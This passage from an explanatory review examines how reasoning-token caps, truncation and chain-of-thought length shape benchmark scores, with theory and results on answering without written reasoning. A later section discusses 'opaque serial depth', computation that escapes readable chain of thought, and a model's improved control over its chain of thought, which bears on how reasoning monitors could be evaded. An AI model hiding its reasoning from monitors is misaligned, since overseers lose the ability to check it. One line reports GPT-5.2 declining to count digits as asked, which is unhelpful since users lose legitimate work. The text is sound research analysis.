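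These two results are compatible even if the reserve did work as described. A reserve inside a fixed total takes its tokens from the reasoning, so on GSM8K the model would have had only 256 tokens to think with. On MATH-500 the answering step came on top of 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so the model had more partial reasoning to use. The answering step also switched the model to non-thinking mode, which pushes it to conclude, whereas a model in the middle of its thinking mostly uses extra tokens to keep thinking. On 64 MATH-500 problems where the thinking was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens, accuracy was 68.8% with the separate step, compared with 37.5% from the fragments alone.

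Not all of that gain comes from lost answers, because with 256 tokens available the model can keep solving the problem as well as report a result it already had. On GSM8K it seems to have done little more than report. Its two steps together averaged 263 tokens, with about 255 used for thinking and around 8 for the answer. That may be why it fell so far short of the non-thinking mode, which had room to work through the problem from the start.

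Nie and colleagues turn the separate step into a general method, which they call split-budget generation. The model first tries each problem without thinking. If it doesn't finish, it thinks up to a cap, and if it doesn't finish that either, the answering step takes over. They compared this on all of MATH-500 with the same procedure minus the answering step. With a thinking cap of 2,048 tokens, the answering step raised accuracy from 55.0% to 67.2%. With 4,096, it raised it only from 71.8% to 74.0%. If e is the accuracy of the answering step on unfinished problems, the gain over the ordinary formula is

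gain = (1 − F) × (e − t)

so it shrinks as more of the reasoning finishes, or as the fragments become easier to score without help. At 2,048 tokens, simply leaving the thinking off still did about as well (68.4%). The method also has a cost that output tokens don't show, because the model has to read its own fragment again before it answers.

### Why other studies report larger or smaller losses

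Three studies that limit reasoning on easy maths seem to disagree about how much harm it does.

| Study | Model | Tokens the limit counts | At the limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | All output: 512 | Generation stops | 56.9% on GSM8K, from 93.1% at 2,048 tokens |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Phi-4-reasoning | All output: 1,024 | Generation stops | 53.5% on basic arithmetic, from 72.2% |
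| Oladri and colleagues | A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Thinking only: 256 | The model goes on to write its answer | At least 95% of the accuracy without the limit |

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, such as adding a list of numbers or finding the median. Phi-4-reasoning normally used about 6,066 tokens on these tasks. When its output was limited to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy fell from 72.23% to 53.48%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a variant trained to reason even longer, fell from 69.54% to 44.33%. (The paper's introduction gives a fall "from 72% to 44%", which combines the first model's starting accuracy with the second model's final accuracy.) Plain Phi-4, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 78.92% with an average of 379 tokens, so the limit would hardly have affected it.

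Phi-4-reasoning still got over half of the questions right, even though its limited responses averaged 1,013.5 tokens, just below the maximum. Nearly all of them must have hit the limit or come close, so most of its correct answers probably came from cut-off text, which means t was high. The published examples suggest why. When asked to divide one number by another, Phi-4-reasoning reached the answer and then checked it three times, using 1,456 tokens where Phi-4 used 47. If the limit cuts off a response like this during the second or third check, the scoring program can still find the right answer in the text.

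The loss in accuracy also depends on the model. Srivastava and colleagues report that the Qwen3 models lost about 60% of their accuracy on the same tasks under the same limit, while Phi-4-reasoning lost 26%. The Qwen3 models normally write only about half as much as Phi-4-reasoning, so the length of a model's reasoning is evidently not enough to predict the loss. It also depends on how early the answer appears and whether the scoring program recognises its format.

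Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) report an outlying result in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*. They used budget forcing to test thinking budgets from 256 to 4,096 tokens. They looked for the smallest budget at which accuracy was at least 95% of the accuracy without a budget, and stayed that high at every larger budget. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, that was 256 tokens, the smallest budget they tried. They conclude that 256 tokens of thinking are enough for routine maths.

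The method explains most of the difference from the other two studies. After the thinking ended, the only limit was 10,000 tokens in total, so the model could work the problem out in its answer, much as the model did in Ma and colleagues' NoThinking condition. The result may show that the model needs little thinking in its thinking block, but not that it needs only 256 tokens of reasoning overall.

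The GSM8K experiment by Nie and colleagues backs this up, since it makes nearly the same comparison within one model. Qwen3-8B scored 18.0% with 256 tokens of thinking and nothing after them. With the same amount of thinking followed by a separate answering step, it scored 67.6%, about 50 points higher. They also tested a different model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, based on Llama, under an ordinary output cap. It scored 19.9% on GSM8K at 256 tokens and 59.6% at 512, so not all distilled R1 models hold up under tight caps.

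The saturation result is also imprecise. Oladri and colleagues used 200 problems from each benchmark, and the model's accuracy without a budget was only 74.0% on GSM8K and 62.5% on MATH-500. For MATH-500, the 95% confidence interval for the smallest sufficient budget runs from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the entire range they tested.

On 200 harder problems from the AIME exams, they found no sufficient budget at all. With a ceiling of 10,000 tokens, the model finished its thinking on 56.5% of the problems and got 96.5% of those right. On the other 43.5% it never stopped thinking, and it got 11.5% of those right. The formula from *The Coupling Tax* fits here as well:

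0.565 × 96.5% + 0.435 × 11.5% = 59.5%

A higher cap may not rescue these unfinished responses. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are known to get stuck in loops, and Oladri and colleagues saw no sign that the unfinished responses were approaching an end. Their test could have caused some of the looping, because they always took the most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition. A tester can't tell just from a response hitting the cap whether it was a few tokens from its answer or stuck in a loop.

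### Signs of a cap in published scores

Average token counts can reveal a cap that comparing accuracy alone would miss. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained small models to reason briefly and compared them with much larger ones. On AIME 2025, two of the large models, listed as Qwen-80B-3B and Kimi-1T-32B, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens and scored 0%. Most likely, every one of their responses hit a 2,048-token cap, since models don't naturally stop at a power of two on every problem.

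Several other models averaged close to 2,048 tokens on AIME. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2,039 and scored 3.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,020 and scored 10.0%. On the easier MATH-500 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1,274 tokens and scored 79.2%. A 2,048-token cap would produce this pattern, because most responses would finish on MATH-500 but few would on AIME.

This affects how to read the claim by Zeng and colleagues that their method can beat strong models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro "under matched reasoning-length budgets". Their best small model, a trained version of Qwen3-8B, averaged 68.3% over four maths benchmarks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 54.4%. But the small model had a cap of 8,192 tokens and had been trained to be brief. If Gemini was writing at its usual length and was being stopped at 2,048 tokens, its score is little evidence of how well it can do maths, though it is some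 evidence of how a model performs under a short cap it hasn't adapted to.

Truncation may have lowered even the small models' baseline scores. Before training, the same 8-billion-parameter model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME with a cap of 8,192, so many of its responses probably didn't finish. Part of the improvement on other benchmarks, where average response lengths were also high, could come from finishing more often rather than reasoning better.

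### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about token limits began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty could be increased gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move.

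The list gets long very quickly. To move n disks, a player first moves the top n − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the n − 1 back on top of it. So if M(n) is the number of moves,

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

and since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2^n − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the list.

Shojaee and colleagues found that the models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones, at around ten disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on how the models reason.

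Lawsen replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He later described it as a joke that had got out of hand, and some of its arithmetic was wrong, but its main objections deserved an answer. The longest lists could not fit within the models' output limits, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. He also pointed out that another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, yet the scoring counted the models' answers to those versions as failures.

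A rough calculation shows how far the token limit can explain the Tower of Hanoi result. Suppose that each move takes 10 tokens to write, and that the cap is 64,000 tokens, the largest in the Apple study:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them once | Fits under 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
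| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

On these assumptions, no model could have passed with 13 disks or more, so the zeros there tell us nothing about reasoning. But the list of moves for ten disks fits easily under the cap, even if the model writes it once while thinking and again in its answer, so the cap can't explain why the models were already failing at ten.

Later tests support this. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) asked for the Tower of Hanoi moves in small batches, so that no response had to be long. The models still struggled at around eight disks. The critics were right about River Crossing. When the same researchers used only solvable puzzles, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs.

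The failures at eight to ten disks may occur because a single illegal move makes the entire list wrong, and longer lists have more chances for one. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 77% chance of a perfect list with 8 disks (0.999^255), a 36% chance with 10 (0.999^1,023), and almost no chance with 13. Accuracy on the whole puzzle would then collapse as disks were added, even though the model was equally reliable on each move.

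Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) removed that problem in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by splitting a 20-disk puzzle into 1,048,575 separate moves. They told the model the strategy and chose each move by a vote among repeated calls to the model. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, which shows that neither the length of the solution nor the individual moves put the puzzle out of reach of a system built on language models. But it doesn't show that a single model could write out the whole list alone, because the voting caught the errors and the researchers supplied the plan.

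The program-writing test has a similar limitation. A model that writes a correct program knows the procedure, or at least remembers a very common textbook example, but it hasn't shown that it can carry out a thousand steps by itself without a mistake, which is what Shojaee and colleagues were measuring. Whether failing at this makes the models' thinking an "illusion" depends partly on what the word means, and most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

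## How much can a model solve with little or no written reasoning?

How much a model can solve without written reasoning depends largely on how many steps it must do in sequence. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has to answer immediately, without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"), it solves 97% of a set of school-level word problems but only 15% of KenKen puzzles, in which every number in a grid restricts the others.

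### Why some tasks need written steps

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer can combine results from the layer below, for that token and all earlier ones. A model with 80 layers can therefore do at most 80 rounds of computation, one after another, before it produces a token. A longer question increases the amount of parallel computation in each round without adding rounds. Each token the model writes joins the input for the next pass through the layers, so a model that writes 100 tokens gets 100 passes, and each can build on the tokens already written.

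Suppose a list of instructions rearranges five different cups in a row, with each instruction acting on the arrangement left by the previous one. A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can record the arrangement after each instruction, but a model that must answer immediately has to do all the computation within its layers. It could merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, reducing 128 instructions to 64, then 32, and to a single one after seven rounds. This takes fewer rounds than following the instructions one at a time, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

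He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, use a version of this puzzle with 60 possible arrangements. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach. For long lists of instructions, the ceiling is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 instructions. The models that wrote down the running arrangement solved every length. Those that answered at once did well on short lists, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones, and extra layers only increased the length at which this happened. Models that learned to write fewer steps than there were instructions also failed.

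Few practical tasks require a model to solve every possible case. He and colleagues point out that even when a fixed-depth model cannot solve every case of a task, it can still use a shortcut to solve nearly all the cases that come up.

### The theorems and their assumptions

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if the circuits can take majority votes. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside this class.

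In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal studied what written tokens add to a transformer with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues summarise the result in *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2026): a transformer can solve any problem that takes an ordinary computer t steps by writing at most t tokens. Proofs of this kind usually have the model simulate a simple computer, with each token recording one step so that later passes can reconstruct the computation's current state. If the number of tokens can grow as a fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists treat as efficiently solvable.

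Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made a stricter assumption. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), their model has finite precision as well as a fixed number of layers, and a chain of thought still lets it solve problems that would otherwise need more and more layers. Li and colleagues also showed that if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length (about 10 for an input of 1,000, about 20 for a million), the model can't solve any class of problem that it couldn't solve without them.

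These theorems only partly predict how a model will do on a particular test. The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but a trained model may not have them. At logarithmic precision, the claim that some efficiently solvable problems need written steps depends on the standard but unproved belief that TC0 is smaller than P. All of the results describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. For a question of a fixed size, a model with enough layers may need no written steps.

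### How many tokens a task needs

Tomlinson and colleagues start from a different bottleneck, how much information can reach the point where the model produces its next token. In their account, wherever you split the input in two, the model can use only two things from the first part. One is a summary, at most *a* bits long, which it prepares before processing the second part. The other is a set of at most *b* tokens, which it looks up based on the contents of the second part. Both *a* and *b* stay the same regardless of input length.

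They prove that three tasks then need a chain of thought at least proportional to the size of the input:

| Task | Question | Tokens needed, at least | Tokens used by their best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Do n binary digits contain more ones than zeros? | Proportional to n | Proportional to n × log n |
| Triplet matching | Do any two of n numbers, added to the last one, give a multiple of a fixed number? | Proportional to n | Proportional to n |
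| Reachability | In a network of n points and m one-way links, is there a route from one point to another? | Proportional to m | Proportional to n² |

Majority is the easiest of these to work by hand. Suppose for now that the model gets 12 digits, has only a two-bit summary of the first six, and can't look anything up. The first half has seven possible counts of ones, from zero to six, but two bits can distinguish only four cases, so at least two counts must share a summary. If those counts are 2 and 4, and the second half contains 4 ones, the totals are 6 and 8. The right answer is "no" for 6, because 6 out of 12 isn't a majority, and "yes" for 8. The model has the same information in both cases, so it gets one wrong.

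Writing helps because the model can look up *b* more digits each time it produces a token. The summary of the first half stays the same, because the model computes it before reading anything that comes later. Suppose the first half has 1,000 digits, *b* is 2 and the model writes 50 tokens. It can then look up about 100 digits, but for the other 900 it has only a summary with four possible values, so it can still be made to fail in the same way. To prevent this, the number of written tokens has to grow in proportion to the number of digits.

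A person would keep a running count of the 1s. For the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, and 4 out of 7 is a majority. Each digit takes one written number, so twice as many digits take twice as much writing.

A long input doesn't always require a long chain of thought. To tell whether the input has an odd or even number of ones, a single bit of information about the first half is enough, so in this account the model can answer immediately. Similarly, if each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read, following k of these pointers takes k tokens, however long the list is.

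The two theories differ on majority. A circuit of fixed depth can take a majority vote in a single layer, so one pass could be enough under He and colleagues' standard. But when Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, its accuracy on majority fell to chance as the strings got longer. That result fits the information-flow account better, although a trained model can also fail at a task its design allows it to solve.

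### GPT-5.2 with 50, 100 and 200 words

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on inputs of 5 to 101 items, with 250 "yes" cases and 250 "no" cases per task at each size. Without reasoning, the model's accuracy on all three tasks soon fell towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, as inputs grew. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size. On simpler tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the model was nearly perfect without reasoning and, when allowed to reason, didn't reason for longer as the input grew.

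They then switched off the separate reasoning and asked the model to reason in its answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and the model did worse as the inputs grew. With 200 words it was nearly perfect even at 101 items, where it had about two words per item, compared with about one under the 100-word limit. The theorems establish only that the required length grows in proportion to the input, so they don't predict where between one and two words per item the model should start to fail.

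The limits were requests in the prompt, so the scores depend partly on how well GPT-5.2 followed them. The Majority task gave no usable result because the model often refused to count digit by digit or immediately gave a wrong total. Its low scores on that task therefore have little to do with the word limit.

### How far reasoning can be compressed

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, studied the minimum length experimentally, using a range of prompts that ask for shorter reasoning. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, models tended to get a question right when the chain was longer than some critical length and wrong when it was shorter, whichever prompt had shortened it. Lee and colleagues proposed that every problem has such a minimum, which they call its token complexity.

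If that is right, the accuracy of a model under a limit of L tokens follows from the critical lengths of the questions:

accuracy at limit L ≈ questions with a critical length of L or less ÷ all questions

Suppose five questions have critical lengths of 20, 50, 80, 150 and 400 tokens. A model would answer 60% of them correctly with a limit of 100 tokens, 80% with a limit of 200, and 100% only with a limit of 400. With that last limit it could use up to 2,000 tokens in total, whereas a model that used exactly what each question needs would use 700. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from telling easy questions from hard ones, and a single cap applies the same limit to both.

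This also makes it hard to interpret a claim that a method shortens reasoning by 30% without loss. The reduction may come entirely from questions on which the model was writing far more than it needed, and a further 30% cut could take many of them below their critical length. Tomlinson and colleagues add that on a task like triplet matching, any fixed limit must eventually fail as the inputs grow, and they recommend testing compression methods on inputs of several sizes. Their results suggest there is room to compress, since GPT-5.2 solved two of the tasks in 200 words but used noticeably more when it chose its own length.

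A chain longer than the critical length can still lead to a wrong answer. Tomlinson and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who found that accuracy rises with chain length, peaks and then falls, because each extra step is another chance for error. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2026), who found that longer chains correlate with lower accuracy in maths and science. Length may not be the cause, since mistakes can also make a chain longer.

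### Skipping the thinking block

In Ma and colleagues' NoThinking condition, the model skipped its thinking block, losing mostly exploration and checking, but still wrote out a solution. When it could make many attempts, it did about as well as with normal thinking, or better. This doesn't show that a model can do without written reasoning, because each token of the solution gives the model another pass through its layers, just as a token in the thinking block would. Neither theory therefore predicts that skipping the block must do much harm.

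The advantage was also clearest on a measure called pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Shorter attempts leave room for more of them. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time with thinking and 40% of the time without, and needs a third as many tokens without. For the price of one long attempt it can make three short ones, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

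1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%

This assumes the attempts are independent, which overstates the gain because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. It also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the three. Ma and colleagues found that the short attempts still offered a better trade-off between accuracy and waiting time when a selection method had to choose the answer.

### Which tasks gain from reasoning

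*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combined the results of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models. It found that written reasoning produced large gains mainly on mathematical and logical tasks, and much smaller gains elsewhere.

Newer models have blurred that line, because they now solve many maths problems without writing anything first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives scores without a chain of thought for two OpenAI models on the same benchmarks:

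| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| GSM1k (school-level word problems) | 84% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Written reasoning can add at most the difference between each score and 100%. For Astra on GSM1k, that is three points. Wei and colleagues found that written steps more than doubled the scores of the largest models of 2022 on GSM8K, a set of similar problems, so a task can stop gaining from written reasoning as models improve. Sudoku, crosswords and KenKen have the most room for improvement. Solving them usually means trying an entry, following its consequences and sometimes going back. Each step depends on the one before,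 so these puzzles are good candidates for serial tasks, though nobody has worked out the ceiling for puzzles of these sizes.

Outsiders can't turn Astra's reasoning off, so the testers behind these scores used low effort and a prompt that asked for immediate recall. They report no hidden reasoning tokens. OpenAI can turn reasoning off, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the range of tasks that Astra manages without it as "greatly expanded". These include tasks that demand an immediate number, which leaves the model no room to reason in its answer.

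The system card also includes a measurement by the UK AI Security Institute, which expresses this ability as a time horizon, meaning how long people need for tasks that the model solves half the time. On competition maths without a chain of thought, the institute measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

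A single time horizon doesn't show how much a model's ability varies between tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives estimates of about 24 minutes for competition maths and 15 seconds for KenKen. A curve fitted to all the short-answer benchmarks together gives 2.5 hours, mostly because Astra gets nearly everything right on ten of them. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and a score of zero on each lowers the estimate to 19 minutes. The essay settles on a range of 8 minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve some of those longer tasks, and that its success doesn't fall with task length in the way the method assumes. The objection seems right, because the time a person needs includes recalling facts and doing routine calculation, which a model can do in parallel. That time is therefore a poor measure of how many steps must be done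 in sequence.

### Direct answers to multi-step questions

In September 2026, Subramani tested the number of steps more directly. He wrote 24 prompts, most of them questions that chain several facts together, and told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to give the final answer on the first token. He ran 22 of the prompts 20 times on each model and the other two 50 times, for 540 samples per model. The token counts showed no reasoning in any sample.

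The most informative prompts form a series. The shortest starts from Belgrade's airport, which bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in his surname and then name the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani left the answers out of his post so that future models wouldn't learn them in training, but a question of the same form shows the work involved. For the explorer after whom Venice's airport is named, the steps are:

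1. The airport is named after Marco Polo.
2. "Polo" has 4 letters.
3. Element 4 is beryllium.

The Danube version replaces "Belgrade" with "the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube." The model has to work out which of Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade is farthest downstream before it can work on the part about the airport. The next version describes the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and the last describes Ulm as the city where Albert Einstein was born.

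| The question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

All four questions have the same answer but differ in the steps needed to reach it. With 50 samples, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the Danube and Ulm results are too close to tell apart. The fall from 62% to 20% is much too large to be due to chance. Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, so the most likely cause is the extra step. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. He estimates that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer such a question, far less than the half hour needed for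 maths problems that Astra can solve.

Repeating a question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but not how well it would answer others. The sample for judging that is 24 prompts, all by one author, and Subramani chose to display the ones he found instructive. He describes the test as unsystematic and suggests that someone else add error bars and more models. Astra never scored lower than Sol, though both scored zero on some prompts, including a cipher. Subramani at first suspected that Astra's high scores on existing tests came from seeing the problems in training, but he no longer thinks so, because he had just made up many of the questions in this test.

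A right answer doesn't prove that the model took every step, as Subramani acknowledges. Most surnames have four to eight letters, so a model that guessed among the matching elements would sometimes be right. This may account for part of Sol's 30% on the Belgrade question. In the longer versions, a model could also get to Belgrade while ignoring the river, because few national capitals have an airport named after an inventor. But if Astra had relied only on this shortcut, its score shouldn't have fallen so sharply when the question mentioned Einstein.

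### What a recurrent design changes

Astra's design may explain part of its lead. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), the publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Such a model runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. A model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times does 100 layers' worth of computation per token.

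The theorems still apply to a looped model if the number of loops is fixed, because the number of rounds doesn't grow with the input. Going from 60 rounds to 100 lets the model handle somewhat longer chains of steps without writing, but it still fails once the input is long enough. Raschka similarly says in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that, in practice, reused layers add hidden computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect. The argument would change only if the number of loops could grow with the input, since hidden loops could then replace written tokens.

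OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* compares this with results from a test of sequential reasoning without a chain of thought. At a 50% success rate, Astra could complete about 4 times as many steps as Sol and 7 times as many as GPT-4, so depth alone appears to be a poor guide to this ability.

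There are several ways to reconcile the two. If a model can merge steps in pairs, as with the cups, each extra round doubles the length of list it can handle, so a small increase in depth allows much longer lists. Subramani suggests that looping especially helps with recall. An ordinary model may work out which fact it needs only after passing the early layers that store it, while a looped model goes through those layers again and can retrieve it then. Part of the gain may also not come from reasoning. According to a later update to the sequential test, Astra seems to use statistical tricks to predict the result on some long but simple problems.

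Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence rather than recurrence, but he finds this unconvincing without a specific mechanism. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture didn't cause this. It also reports that this control improved together with the ability to answer without a chain of thought. The two abilities may have improved for the same reason, but OpenAI's statement about control doesn't settle why Astra got better at answering without a chain of thought.

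Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to compare such designs. Opaque serial depth, which builds on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that never passes through something people can read, such as a written token. For an ordinary transformer with 80 layers, that path is about 80 layers long even if the model writes 1,000 tokens, because information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text. A looped model might not have this limit. If its early layers at one token could read stored results from its late layers at the previous token, computation could build up from token to token without appearing in the text. Pachocki's factor of two rules this out for Astra only if OpenAI counts such paths when it measures depth.

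## Does a larger reasoning budget raise the score?

A larger reasoning budget usually raises the score until it levels off, at a point that depends on the task. Testers who allow more tokens often also allow more tool calls, attempts or feedback on mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from reasoning. On a few tests, models scored lower when they reasoned for longer.

### What the AI Security Institute varied

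In the widest study, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models. Most of these tests need an agent, meaning a model that is called repeatedly and uses tools, such as a command line, between calls.

The study kept the limit on each call at 16,000 reasoning tokens. The gains came from a separate budget for the whole attempt, which ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens depending on the benchmark. They therefore show the effect of letting a model make more calls, each with the same reasoning limit.

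The total budget counts the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, and on each one it reads 60,000 tokens of earlier work and writes 2,000 new ones. It has used 6.2 million tokens but written only 200,000 of them.

McFadyen and colleagues didn't run separate tests at small and large budgets. They let each attempt run on and noted how many tokens it had used when it first submitted a correct answer, so that on most of the benchmarks

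score at budget t = attempts that had succeeded by t tokens ÷ all attempts

Three techniques let the models use such large budgets. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part. The model could submit up to 999 answers. To prevent loops, a second model ended the attempt if it detected three or more equivalent answers in a row.

Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback and five without. With feedback, the model was told whether each submission was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. Without feedback, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. All the cybersecurity results come from attempts with feedback.

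### Gains by benchmark

The table compares each cap with the largest budget that published evaluations typically allow. The gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Increase | Gain with feedback | Gain without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78-fold | 15.5 | 8.3 |
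| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 10-fold | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4-fold | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625-fold | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9-fold | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The budget increases differ so much that the gains aren't directly comparable. Terminal-Bench gained about one point, but its budget rose by less than half. HealthBench gained almost nothing from a 625-fold increase, which is much better evidence than the Terminal-Bench result that extra tokens don't help, at least in this set-up. The FrontierMath gain is imprecise because the study used only 12 of its problems, so a 12-point gain equals between one and two problems.

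McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as still rising if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points per doubling. This threshold is low enough that on Terminal-Bench, where each model made 430 attempts in each condition, two successes during the last doubling were enough to meet it.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the cap, as were all ten on a set of 71 hacking exercises with a cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with a cap of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. The other two had levelled off, probably for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low level, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

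On Humanity's Last Exam, no model's score levelled off before the usual budget of 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of the six scores levelled off between that point and the cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off first. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

A curve can go flat because the model has stopped looking for new answers, not only because it keeps trying and failing. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of attempts on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and the rest ran out of tokens. An even larger budget would have changed little for the models that had stopped looking.

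### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues divide progress between model generations into reach (how many tasks a model can solve in at least two attempts), reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how many tokens it needs to solve them).

Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a model could solve a task of average difficulty at least twice rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking exercises and 25 on Terminal-Bench, but only 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved everywhere except HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking exercises, but there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

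This suggests why a small budget can hide progress. Extra tokens help little when a model has no promising approach to a task. Once a model can solve harder tasks, some of its new successes take many steps, and a small budget would end those attempts before they succeed.

Newer models' scores rose clearly faster with extra tokens on the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but this difference between newer and older models was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, newer models also tended to gain less from submitting again, probably because they solved more tasks with their first answer.

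### Feedback and repeated attempts

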